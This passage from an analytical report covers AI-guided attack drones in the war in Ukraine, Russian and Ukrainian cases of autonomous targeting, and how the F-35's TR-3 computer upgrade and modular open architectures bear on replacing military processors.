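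CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, a much larger improvement than the formula requires. These figures come from interviews, not a trial. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the technology. CSIS also says that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits only the 20% starting point. From 10%, they would become seven to eight times as likely.

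The two rates may also cover different sets of drones. A pilot turns on the guidance only after finding and confirming a target, so a drone that crashes on the way never uses it. If the 70–80% rate covers only drones that got that far, and half of all launched drones do, the rate for all launches would be 35–40%. That would still easily justify a $100 module and just about justify a $620 one for an ordinary pilot.

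The formula leaves out training time, which matters to an army short of people. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, while manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. But such drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

### From staying level to choosing a target

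People call many of these drones "autonomous", a word that covers functions leaving very different decisions to software. Stabilisation, which keeps the drone level, is the simplest and needs neither a camera nor AI. Consumer drones such as the DJI Mavic also hold their position when the pilot lets go of the controls. FPV drones leave much more of the flying to the pilot, which makes them agile but hard to master.

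Because both sides jam GPS, drones can navigate by camera instead. The computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite images, or estimates the drone's movement from how the ground shifts between video frames. Both methods need visible detail on the ground. Camera-based navigation from Skydio, an American drone maker, at first worked only below 30 metres, and the company had to improve the software to reach 300 metres.

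Ukraine's long-range drones rely on such navigation to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 km wide along the border. A drone that navigates by itself may still need a person to complete the attack. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route autonomously, but an operator mostly steers the final approach.

Most of the Ukrainian modules follow a target that a person has chosen. In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot flips a switch when the target is on the screen. One program then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. Manufacturers described the VGI-9 as one of the most widely used of these systems. It can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, and it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a weak point.

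Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, has a cruder homing system. According to CSIS's 2026 study of Russia, the basic system follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It does not classify the object, so the operator has to distinguish a tank from a tractor before locking on.

To choose a target, a drone needs an object detector and a rule about which kinds of object to attack. The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Detecting objects takes little computing. The Russian V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a free object detector released in 2020. The small version of YOLOv5 performs about 16.5 billion operations per image, so processing 30 images a second takes about half a trillion operations a second. That is less than 1% of the peak rate Nvidia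 advertises for its $249 Jetson board.

A computer of this kind can therefore serve a drone that attacks a target chosen by a person or one that chooses the target itself, so finding such a computer in a wreck does not show which function it performed. For narrow detectors, processing power is no longer the main obstacle to autonomous weapons. Armed forces have to decide whether they trust the detector enough to let it trigger an attack.

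### What investigators found in Russian drones

CSIS drew much of its hardware evidence from a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons. In January 2026 it identified 705 parts from drones that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States made almost 57% of the processors. The count includes every processor that could theoretically run AI, and CSIS cautions that the parts alone do not confirm that a drone was autonomous.

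The V2U, which has a Jetson Orin computer, is stronger evidence. Its attack version can carry a warhead of up to 3 kg a distance of 40 to 60 km. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so operators could have communicated with them. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

The missing modems are good evidence that nobody controlled the later drones in flight. They do not show how the drones picked their targets, because a drone without a modem can still fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. CSIS bases its account of target selection on reports about the software and on observed behaviour. In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign of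 group decision-making, but V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

CSIS also infers from images that V2Us may recognise one another by markings on their wings and fly in groups without radio contact, but says it cannot confirm this. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

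In the best-documented case, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

Ukrainian experts examined wreckage from this attack and from other Molniya strikes on the city. They found cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Russians had not encrypted its computer, so the experts could view stored images of the terrain and read code that, they said, showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

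The investigators inferred from these findings that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software chose the exact aim point, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Bondar told the Times that the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

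This account is plausible, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Ukraine is a party to the war and supplied the experts and the wreckage. The Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though officials showed reporters the Nvidia modules in two others. The code is evidence of what the software could attack, but it is not a record of what the software selected on that flight.

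Even if the account is right, target selection was only part of what went wrong. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone hit a building on the way, killing the three civilians. A human pilot might have avoided the building, but Russia would still have been attacking a civilian site.

The evidence about Russian missiles is weaker. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile, and said that this "may indicate" the use of AI. The module might recognise targets, but it might equally compare terrain images for navigation. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, similarly says that a Jetson in an upgraded Shahed-type attack drone is believed to support target recognition. The S-71 finding does show that Russia uses the same family of cheap computers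 in a cruise missile and in a foam-and-plywood drone.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, made public on 10 June 2026, that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, attributes the claim to the drone maker who supplied the technology and spoke to New Scientist at a press conference held by the Ukrainian embassy. He said it was a test and that Ukraine never used the system more widely.

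A supplier has an obvious reason to advertise such a result. If he is right, the test preceded CSIS's statement in early 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Small Wars Journal says the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported combat use of fully autonomous weapons against people. However, in an earlier, disputed case, a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones, which it described as autonomous weapons, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not say whether the drones killed anyone.

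Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. In Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, Ukrainian military officials say that people still make the decisions about lethal force. That is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's statement about Crimea, though it may be true of ordinary operations.

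### Many cheap drones or a few costly platforms

Cheap processors seem to favour armies that buy many expendable drones over those that buy a few expensive platforms. If a computer costing a few hundred dollars can provide guidance that once required a costly missile, an army can afford to lose most of what it launches. Russia's experience offers some support for this argument. CSIS puts the initial price of the Molniya at around $300 and that of the Lancet at around $50,000. The Lancet is a more sophisticated Russian attack drone with similar capabilities. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

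At those prices, one Lancet costs as much as 167 Molniyas. But the twin-engine Molniya-2 probably costs more than the original, and a Molniya with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, a tenth as much as a Lancet. Adding a $249 computer would raise the price of a $300 drone by 83% and that of a Lancet by 0.5%. Launch counts don't measure how many drones hit their targets or what they destroyed.

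The drone's other parts improve more slowly than its processor. Batteries store perhaps 5% more energy per kilogram each year, a rate that would double their capacity in about 14 years, while computing efficiency doubles every one to three years. The V2U's designers faced this limit. They used a petrol engine to fly more than 100 km, and they replaced the warhead with extra batteries to make a reconnaissance version that stays up longer.

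Payload is an equally hard limit for small drones. An American Tomahawk cruise missile carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms over more than 1,000 kilometers. Carrying the same weight would take 150 V2Us, and each could fly only a fraction of that distance. Many small explosions also cannot destroy a bunker that one large warhead could.

Larger aircraft are also better at finding targets, because they can stay in the air much longer. The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, can fly for 8 to 10 hours. In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian forces launched one from about 40 km behind the front, flew it another 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air defence battery, which they then struck with rockets. Ukraine ordered more than 200 drones from the manufacturer, Shield AI, which could build only 120 a year at the time.

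Small drones are easier to build, and Ukraine made nearly 2 million of them in 2024. Their makers still need motors, batteries and other parts, and China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. Fitting AI modules to the drones also takes time. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, needs several weeks to a month to integrate its targeting module with a new model of drone.

Cheaper chips do not reduce the work of planning a mission. A long-range drone's route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. One Lyutyi operator described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, with minute-by-minute instructions and information from satellites and radar.

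Defenders cannot stop a drone by jamming a control link it doesn't use, but they can try to deceive it with decoys such as inflatable tanks, which both armies use. Fog, snow and darkness also still limit its cameras. CSIS reports that AI can spot some decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the main weaknesses of automatic recognition. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises. Without a radio link, operators also cannot call the drone back or see whether it hit its target.

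Cheap processors help defenders too. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and AI to identify drones by their sound, and each station costs about $500. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, detects drones up to 4.8 km away and usually reports them within 12 seconds. When Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the system. The Fourth Law plans to build sentry drones that would take off by themselves and destroy incoming FPV drones.

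The case for expendable drones is strongest near the front, where targets are tens of kilometres away and a few kilograms of explosive are enough. It is much weaker for attacks on hardened or distant targets. Even near the front, we cannot tell from falling chip prices whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

### Who gains from cheap onboard AI

Many people argue that commercial chips spread military power to weaker states and armed groups, which Carnegie AI Safety calls the "democratization of warfare". Ukrainian developers rely heavily on open-source software, and ZIR trained its recognition model on open-source data. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed the Molniya in small workshops before the Russian government paid to mass-produce it. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian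 drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

This is good evidence that a state can field such drones without its own advanced chip industry. It is weaker evidence about armed groups. A group that buys the same computers and downloads the same software may be able to build a few guided drones, but it still can't launch thousands a month. Russia and Ukraine also had large armies, many engineers and years of combat in which to test their designs.

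Carnegie AI Safety expects the trend to reverse. It argues that the next drones will carry a language model, which would direct the separate programs for vision, flight and navigation and could run a whole mission. One person could command a swarm of them in ordinary language. The model's decisions would depend on the information it received, and the United States and China collect far more information than anyone else through satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies. In 2024, Palantir's Maven system had 179 live data feeds. Drones already waiting in enemy airspace could use this information to find and strike a target within minutes instead of hours, leaving little time for human review.

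The argument is a forecast about drones that armed forces have not yet fielded in large numbers, if at all, and language models still run slowly on small computers. Communications are another weakness, because information loaded before launch goes out of date and the enemy may cut the link that carries updates. The article suggests directional optical links, which are hard to jam but need a clear line of sight. A superpower's data would therefore help least in the heavily jammed areas where onboard AI is most useful.

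Smaller states can also collect a great deal of data. Ukraine's Delta system receives tens of terabytes of video, images, sound and text a day, and Ukraine gets satellite images from commercial companies. About 200,000 people actively use a phone app to report missiles and drones. The defence ministry has built a large set of labelled battlefield images that approved companies can use to train their models. The ministry found that small models trained for particular kinds of footage were more accurate than one comprehensive model, which is encouraging for countries that cannot afford the largest systems.

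Better data seems to give a larger advantage in long-range attacks than near the front, where a scout drone can find the target and a $100 module can finish the attack. Ukraine plans many of its deep strikes with intelligence from its allies, and a state without such allies or its own satellites would have much less information to plan with. A state with few satellites may still be able to hit a fixed target such as a refinery, but it will struggle to find a mobile missile launcher 1,000 km away, whatever processor its drones carry.

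## Aircraft that outlive their computers

A drone maker can put a better processor in next month's drones, but an air force has to fit it into aircraft it already owns, and may have to repeat the upgrade several times before those aircraft retire. The chip usually costs little compared with the software, testing and cooling, which take most of the time and money.

### Chip generations in one fighter's life

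The Pentagon set the F-35's requirements in 2000, began production in 2006 and plans a 77-year life cycle for the fleet, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The last F-35s should retire around 2088. The table uses one chip generation every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

| F-35 milestone | Year | Chip generations since 2000 |
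|---|---|---|
| Requirements set | 2000 | 0 |
| Production begins | 2006 | 3 |
| First squadron ready for combat | 2015 | 7.5 |
| Combat-ready deliveries with the third main computer (planned) | 2026 | 13 |
| Last aircraft retires (planned) | 2088 | 44 |

A factory needs a mostly settled design, so the start of F-35 production roughly marks the design freeze. Four to five chip generations passed between that date and the first combat-ready squadron. Another 36 would pass before the last F-35 retires, though chips may not keep improving for that long. An individual jet has a shorter life than the type, since Lockheed Martin designed the airframe for 8,000 flight hours. At 250 hours a year, that is 32 years, or 16 chip generations of two years each.

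### When the chip maker moves on

Chip makers drop a product when their main customers stop buying it, often within a few years, and military orders are too small to keep it in production. Peter Sandborn, an engineer at the University of Maryland who studies the problem, has described a US Navy sonar system in which more than 70% of the electronic parts had gone out of production before the Navy installed the first unit.

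The simplest response is to stockpile. Suppose an air force has 500 aircraft with two processors each, and 2% of the processors fail each year. It needs 20 spares a year, or 600 for 30 years. If the failure rate turns out to be 3%, the stock runs out ten years early, long after the manufacturer has stopped making the processor. Maintainers then have to buy from brokers, some of whom sell fakes. A Senate investigation found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts.

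The alternative is to redesign the computer around a chip that is still on sale. Engineers then have to adapt the software, because the new chip may handle instructions, memory and timing differently. A program that relied on one calculation finishing before another can fail when both run faster. Testers have to check the old functions again, first in a laboratory and then in flight, and mechanics have to install the new computer in every aircraft. Until every aircraft has one, the air force has to maintain two versions of the software. By the time the mechanics finish, the replacement chip may be going out of production too.

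### Calpin's warning and the Comanche

In 2000 Ensign Calpin, a US naval intelligence officer, argued in a U.S. Naval Institute article that slow replacement is dangerous as well as expensive. Calpin built on the work of John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to keep reacting.

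Calpin applied this to buying weapons. A rival could watch the United States choose a new weapon, build a countermeasure from commercial electronics and field it while the American weapon was still in development. Even a much weaker rival could do this if it had fewer purchasing rules and one well-chosen device.

Calpin's main example was the RAH-66 Comanche, a scout helicopter that the US Army first proposed in 1982 and expected to field about 22 years later. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about 2,000-fold in that time. Calpin used the popular figure of 18 months, which gives 26,000-fold growth, but the argument holds at either rate.

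The Army cancelled the Comanche in February 2004, after spending about $7 billion and building two prototypes. Army leaders said that drones could do much of the scouting and that protecting the helicopter against newer threats would cost too much. They put the remaining money into existing helicopters and drones. In February 2024 the Army also cancelled a later scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, and pointed to what drones and cheap sensors were doing in Ukraine. Cheaper electronics overtook both helicopters mainly by giving the Army another way to scout, whereas Calpin had expected the trouble to come from an enemy's countermeasure.

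Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, provides better evidence for the countermeasure argument. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was about 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

Calpin's argument has held up less well for large aircraft, which rivals are also slow to build. Russia's Su-57 fighter first flew in January 2010, and the Russian air force received its first production aircraft almost eleven years later. No rival is known to have fielded a cheap device that makes the F-35 useless. The argument therefore seems stronger when a rival can respond with a new jamming signal or a software change than when it needs a new radar, missile or aircraft.

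Calpin also warned about "lock-in", in which an early design choice limits everything that comes later. Between the world wars, the Royal Navy built carriers with closed hangars, where crews could not warm up aircraft engines, and British carrier aircraft fell behind American and Japanese ones. The F-35 has a similar problem because its designers sized its cooling system for far fewer electronics than the aircraft now carries.

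### The F-35's third computer

Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, replaces the F-35's main processor, memory system and cockpit display. The processor combines data from the radar, cameras and other sensors, and the display shows the result to the pilot. The Pentagon wanted more processing power and memory for Block 4, a package of new weapons, radar improvements and electronic warfare functions. The previous computer, TR-2, cannot support many of these upgrades.

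When Lockheed Martin chose a supplier for the TR-3 processor in 2018, it promised 25 times the computing power at a quarter of the unit cost, with more stable software. The defence website 19FortyFive puts the gain more loosely at an order of magnitude. TR-3 followed TR-2 by roughly ten years, so a 25-fold gain is equivalent to doubling about every 2.2 years. That is an ordinary rate of progress for chips, but the aircraft gets the whole gain in a single upgrade.

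The Edge Singapore reports that the upgrade was supposed to cost $712 million and that the Pentagon is absorbing $1.14 billion in extra costs. The total, about $1.85 billion, is consistent with both the often-quoted $1.8 billion and GAO's latest figure of $1.9 billion.

A test jet first flew with TR-3 in January 2023 (Losey, 2023, *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades*). Six months later Lockheed Martin was building jets with the new computer, but the US military would not accept them because the computer did not work well enough. Deliveries stopped from July 2023 to July 2024, and up to 110 aircraft reportedly went into storage (The Aviationist, 2026, *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025*).

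The Pentagon ended the halt by lowering its demands. In April 2024 the programme's head told Congress that new jets would come with an early version of the software, without full combat capability, and that officials might have to "reimagine" Block 4 (Breaking Defense, 2024). In July the military began accepting these jets for training. The commander of US Air Forces in Europe warned that month that TR-3's problems were not over (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

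By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 jets that could not be used in combat. It withheld about $5 million of the payment for each jet, or up to $870 million in all, but GAO notes that the government still paid most of the price. Officials defended the deal partly by saying that it was risky to leave more than 100 new fighters parked at the contractor's sites.

Lockheed Martin told the F-35 programme that it would begin delivering combat-capable aircraft with the TR-3 computer upgrade in 2026, about three years late. That is eight years, or four chip generations, after the company chose the supplier of the upgrade's processor.

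### Separating the hardware faults from the software faults

The first hardware problem was the processor, whose design was immature when production began, so the supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. Lockheed Martin increased testing and supervised the supplier more closely, and by July 2025 officials said that the processor no longer delayed the programme. A second device, a set of cameras that gives the pilot a view all around the aircraft and detects missiles, was still in testing and would not be ready until 2026. Ordinary parts shortages made the delays worse. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, over 1,600 of them for TR-3.

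The software was unstable, causing the radar and cockpit displays to fail on the ground and in flight. Test pilots also found that the system did not start reliably, which GAO attributes to a combination of software and hardware flaws.

Old software can be hard to move to a new computer, even a faster one. The first TR-3 software was mostly meant to reproduce TR-2's functions on the new computer, but the developers could not make it stable and switched off some combat functions that older jets already had. The programme had a similar problem in 2016, when pilots sometimes had to restart the radar in flight after engineers had moved existing software to the then-new TR-2 computer.

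The delays also reduced the scope of Block 4. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026, but it now plans to deliver fewer, in 2031 at the earliest. The last full cost estimate, from 2021, was $16.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

*F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports that the US services had received 158 jets with TR-3 by the end of September 2025. These made up almost a fifth of the services' 812 F-35s, and none was ready for combat. The F-35 fleet had received no new combat capability during the fiscal year. The programme office itself had judged the first two versions of TR-3 software unsuitable for operational tests, in which military crews try out a weapon under realistic conditions. DOT&E expected those tests to start with the third version.

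Some news reports, including Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026), applied the phrase "predominately unusable" to TR-3, but DOT&E had used it for new software written for the older TR-2 jets. Developers planned three iterations of that software and needed at least thirteen. They had worked on it for more than 45 months since its first test flight, compared with 13 months for each of the two previous versions.

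TR-3 probably made that delay worse. The programme had converted most of its development test aircraft to the new computer, so it had few left for testing TR-2 software. An upgrade can therefore delay software for the aircraft that have not received it.

There is less public evidence for the months since then. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who heads the programme, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June (*To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*, 2026) that it had fielded 22 of the original Block 4 capabilities, seven of them in "last year's upgrade", and planned six more for the summer. This is hard to reconcile with DOT&E's finding of no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. The upgrade may have arrived after the fiscal year ended in September, or Masiello may have counted functions that DOT&E had not yet judged fit for combat.

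A 2026 GAO report on F-35 modernisation could have helped to settle the matter, but the Pentagon blocked its publication, the first such block in more than twenty years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) adds that the defence ministry in Britain, which also flies the jet, had not seen the report.

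GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on software delays that held back new jets, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion, so TR-3 explains only some of the decline.

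Mechanics have meanwhile begun upgrading older jets to TR-3, and a Navy depot in North Carolina completed its first F-35Bs in June 2026 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). In September 2025, more than 600 American F-35s still had older computers, so the military will probably need two lines of software for years. New jets sometimes have to wait for electronics too. The Marine Corps has accepted six F-35s without radar because it is waiting for a new radar model.

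### How more computing wears out an engine

The F-35's engine drives the generator that powers its electronics, and it also helps cool them. A stealth fighter cannot add large air scoops for cooling because they would reflect radar, so the F-35 transfers much of its heat to its fuel and drives its cooling system with compressed air from the engine. When the electronics need more cooling, the system takes more air. The engine then has to run hotter to produce the same thrust, and its hottest parts wear out sooner.

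More efficient chips reduce this effect but may not cancel it. If computing per watt keeps growing 14-fold every ten years, a computer with 25 times the computing power of one from ten years earlier will draw about 1.8 times as much electricity (25 ÷ 14). This is an illustration, and TR-3's actual consumption may differ.

Programme officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the F-35's life-cycle cost. That is about $15 million for each of the 2,470 jets the US plans to buy, and twenty times the cost of TR-3. Only part of this cost comes from the computer, because the radar and electronic warfare equipment also need power and cooling. The estimate does not break the cost down by system.

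The programme identified the problem in 2008, but officials decided it was too late to redesign the engine because they had already finished designing and checking it. Production of an upgraded engine core should now start in 2031, 23 years, or more than eleven chip generations, after the problem was found. An upgrade to the cooling system should follow in 2033. The programme wants to deliver the functions that depend on both upgrades the same year, which leaves almost no room for delay.

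The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, has a $1.3 billion contract to reduce the upgrade's technical risks and passed a design review in September 2026 (Satam, 2026, *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Completes Risk Reduction Design Review*). A year earlier, GAO had found that two of the turbine-blade technologies were still immature. The Pentagon can buy a better processor at any time, but until the 2030s it will have to limit heat to what the current aircraft can remove or accept more engine wear.

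### Why an old computer may be good enough

Many of an aircraft's computing tasks hardly grow. A flight-control computer has to adjust the control surfaces many times a second, and how often depends on how the aircraft flies. A processor that was fast enough for that job in 2006 will still be fast enough in 2040. Until 2019, the US Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, to run part of its nuclear command network. The disks worked, and hackers could not reach them over the internet.

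Combat offers some support for keeping old computers in fighters too. *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (2026) cites recent operations, including Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, as evidence of the F-35's maturity. Masiello runs the programme and was asking Congress for money, but the jets did fly those missions, and no American F-35 with the newer TR-3 computer was ready for combat in June 2025. Iran's air defences were weaker than China's, however, so success there does not show that the older computer would be enough in a harder war.

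Stable software is also valuable in itself. In fiscal 2025, testers filed 17 reports of faults in the new TR-2 software, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. A pilot who has learned to trust a missile warning is worse off if an update breaks it. Changes to displays and procedures can also require retraining, and the programme has trained almost 3,500 pilots and 21,000 maintainers in about twenty countries.

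Old software is not necessarily stable, and the military measures its stability badly. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset their mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system can't record these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them.

Old computers are hardest to justify for tasks that the enemy can change. An F-35 has to recognise new radars and missiles, and the Pentagon designed the Block 4 upgrade partly for threats that have appeared since 2000. Such tasks may need a new mission computer every few years, while the flight controls can keep theirs for decades. An air force can follow both schedules only if it can replace the mission computer without retesting the flight-control computer.

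## Separating the computer from the vehicle

An air force that wants to replace a mission computer every few years has to keep each change from affecting the flight controls. Designers try to do this with an open architecture, whose published interfaces let engineers replace computers and software without redesigning the platform. The Pentagon calls this a modular open systems approach and has encouraged it in weapons electronics for about thirty years. Programmes still apply it unevenly, partly because the costs come years before the savings.

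### What can change without touching the rest

A platform's computing has several layers. The bottom layer is the processor and its memory. The operating system runs on the processor and divides its time and memory among applications, the programs that do tasks such as keeping an aircraft stable or planning a route. Applications exchange messages with one another and with equipment such as radios using a standard interface, which is a published description of those messages, including their units and timing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) compares such standards to the household wall socket, which works with any brand of appliance.

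A route planner might send the flight-control program the message "fly to this point at 8,000 metres". That program works out how to move the control surfaces and sends back the aircraft's position and fuel level. Engineers can install a different route planner as long as it uses the same messages. They can also program the flight controls to reject any command that would overstress the wings, so a mistake in the new planner is less likely to destroy the aircraft.

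The American weapons company Anduril demonstrated such a replacement on 24 February 2026 with its YFQ-44A, a jet-powered drone designed to accompany fighters. The drone's flight autonomy software handles basic operations and safety, while its mission autonomy software works out how to carry out a pilot's general orders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the drone took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's mission program, Hivemind, took over for a series of tests. Without landing, the drone then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, and repeated the tests. The switch changed only the mission application and left the airframe, engine and flight software as they were.

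Replacing the processor is harder. Engineers have to adapt the operating system to the new chip, and although the applications should in principle run as they are, they often need changes too, as the F-35's developers found.

### What the law requires and what programmes do

In December 2016, Congress required by law that major programmes entering development after 1 January 2019 use the approach "to the maximum extent practicable". Before the main development phase, the approving official must confirm in writing that the programme has clearly defined its main interfaces, using widely supported standards where suitable ones exist, and has arranged to obtain the necessary rights to those interfaces. If a programme does not use the approach, the official must state in writing that using it is not practicable.

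A later law required the Pentagon to set up shared stores of interface documents so that one programme can reuse another's work. Congress also extended the basic requirement to programmes that aim to finish within five years, but GAO found that the Pentagon had not explained in its policy how these programmes should meet it.

Of the 20 programmes GAO reviewed, 14 reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent. That figure probably overstates their use of it. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate was among the 14, although its planning documents did not identify the main components that the Navy might later replace. Only four programmes listed a minimum set of such components when they asked companies for proposals.

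None of the 20 programmes had formally compared the costs and benefits of an open design. Managers mostly considered the cost and delay during development. The B-52 bomber's radar programme, for example, dropped its plan for an open design, which would have cost $40 million to $60 million and which officials feared would delay the radar. The programme still fell ten months behind because of test failures and other problems.

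Two missiles show how much the choice of a modular design depends on the people in charge. The Navy's AARGM-ER and the Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon both descend from the same anti-radar missile. The Navy programme decided that a modular design was not practicable, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force programme first proposed to repackage the Navy's missile to fit inside an F-35, but its leaders rejected that plan and ordered a modular design, with rights to the interfaces. They expected to pay more during development and less for later upgrades, though this was still a forecast when GAO reported.

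Without a common standard, engineers have to build a separate connection for every pairing of a program with an aircraft, so six mission programs and three aircraft need 18 connections (6 × 3). With a standard, each program and each aircraft needs only one, or nine in all (6 + 3). But one program and one aircraft need two connections with the standard instead of one. This helps explain the managers' reluctance, because a manager responsible for a single aircraft sees an added cost, and the savings appear only across a whole group of programmes. Only two of the nine offices GAO asked about such groups had a formal process for coordinating modular designs.

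Some programmes have reasonable grounds for refusing a modular design. A Space Force weather programme plans to launch only two satellites and cannot economically upgrade them in orbit. Pentagon engineering officials still argued that other satellites could reuse modular parts.

### Rights, timing and spare room

An interface is open in practice only if the government may show its description to a rival supplier. The government needs to know what a radar sends and receives, but not how it works inside. If the original contractor owns the interface description, the government has to buy the rights or keep buying upgrades from the same company.

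Contractors have good reason to keep those rights. GAO puts operation and support at about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost. A company can bid low for the development contract and recover the money later through upgrades that only it can make. The government's bargaining position is strongest before it chooses a contractor. The Army made good use of that position when it judged bids for its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft partly on the quality of their open designs.

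Timing is a technical obstacle. A flight-control program may have to finish its calculations every 20 milliseconds. Many aircraft use operating systems that reserve a fixed time slot for each program, for example 5 milliseconds for flight control, 8 for sensors and 7 for the mission application. If a new mission application needs 10 milliseconds, the system cuts it off after 7, which protects flight control but makes the mission application's answer late.

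Modern chips complicate this separation because they run several programs at once on separate cores. The cores usually share a path to memory, so a demanding program on one can slow a program on another, even if both use a standard message format. Engineers therefore have to measure the worst-case running time, which may be far longer than the average and can change when a new application is added.

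Open interfaces also create security risks. Officials told GAO that published interfaces may help an enemy find weaknesses, and each additional supplier is another company an enemy can try to infiltrate. But a modular design makes it easier to replace a component once someone has found a weakness in it.

Finally, a new computer needs space, electricity and cooling, which designers have to provide years in advance. Even with an open interface, an aircraft cannot use a new processor that it cannot cool. Suppose the software's demand for computing doubles every two years while efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, the rate since 2000. After ten years the computer will need about 2.2 times as much power (2^(10/2 − 10/2.6)). An aircraft with a 1-kilowatt computer would need another 1.2 kilowatts of generating and cooling capacity, unused at delivery. That spare capacity adds weight and cost, so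 it is easy to cut when a programme has to save either.

### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The main test of these ideas is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is buying uncrewed jets that take orders from the pilots of crewed fighters. The Air Force owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the interface between mission and flight software. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes it as a baseline of standard interfaces and reference code, with a development kit for companies that write mission software. The aircraft makers are responsible for integrating that software.

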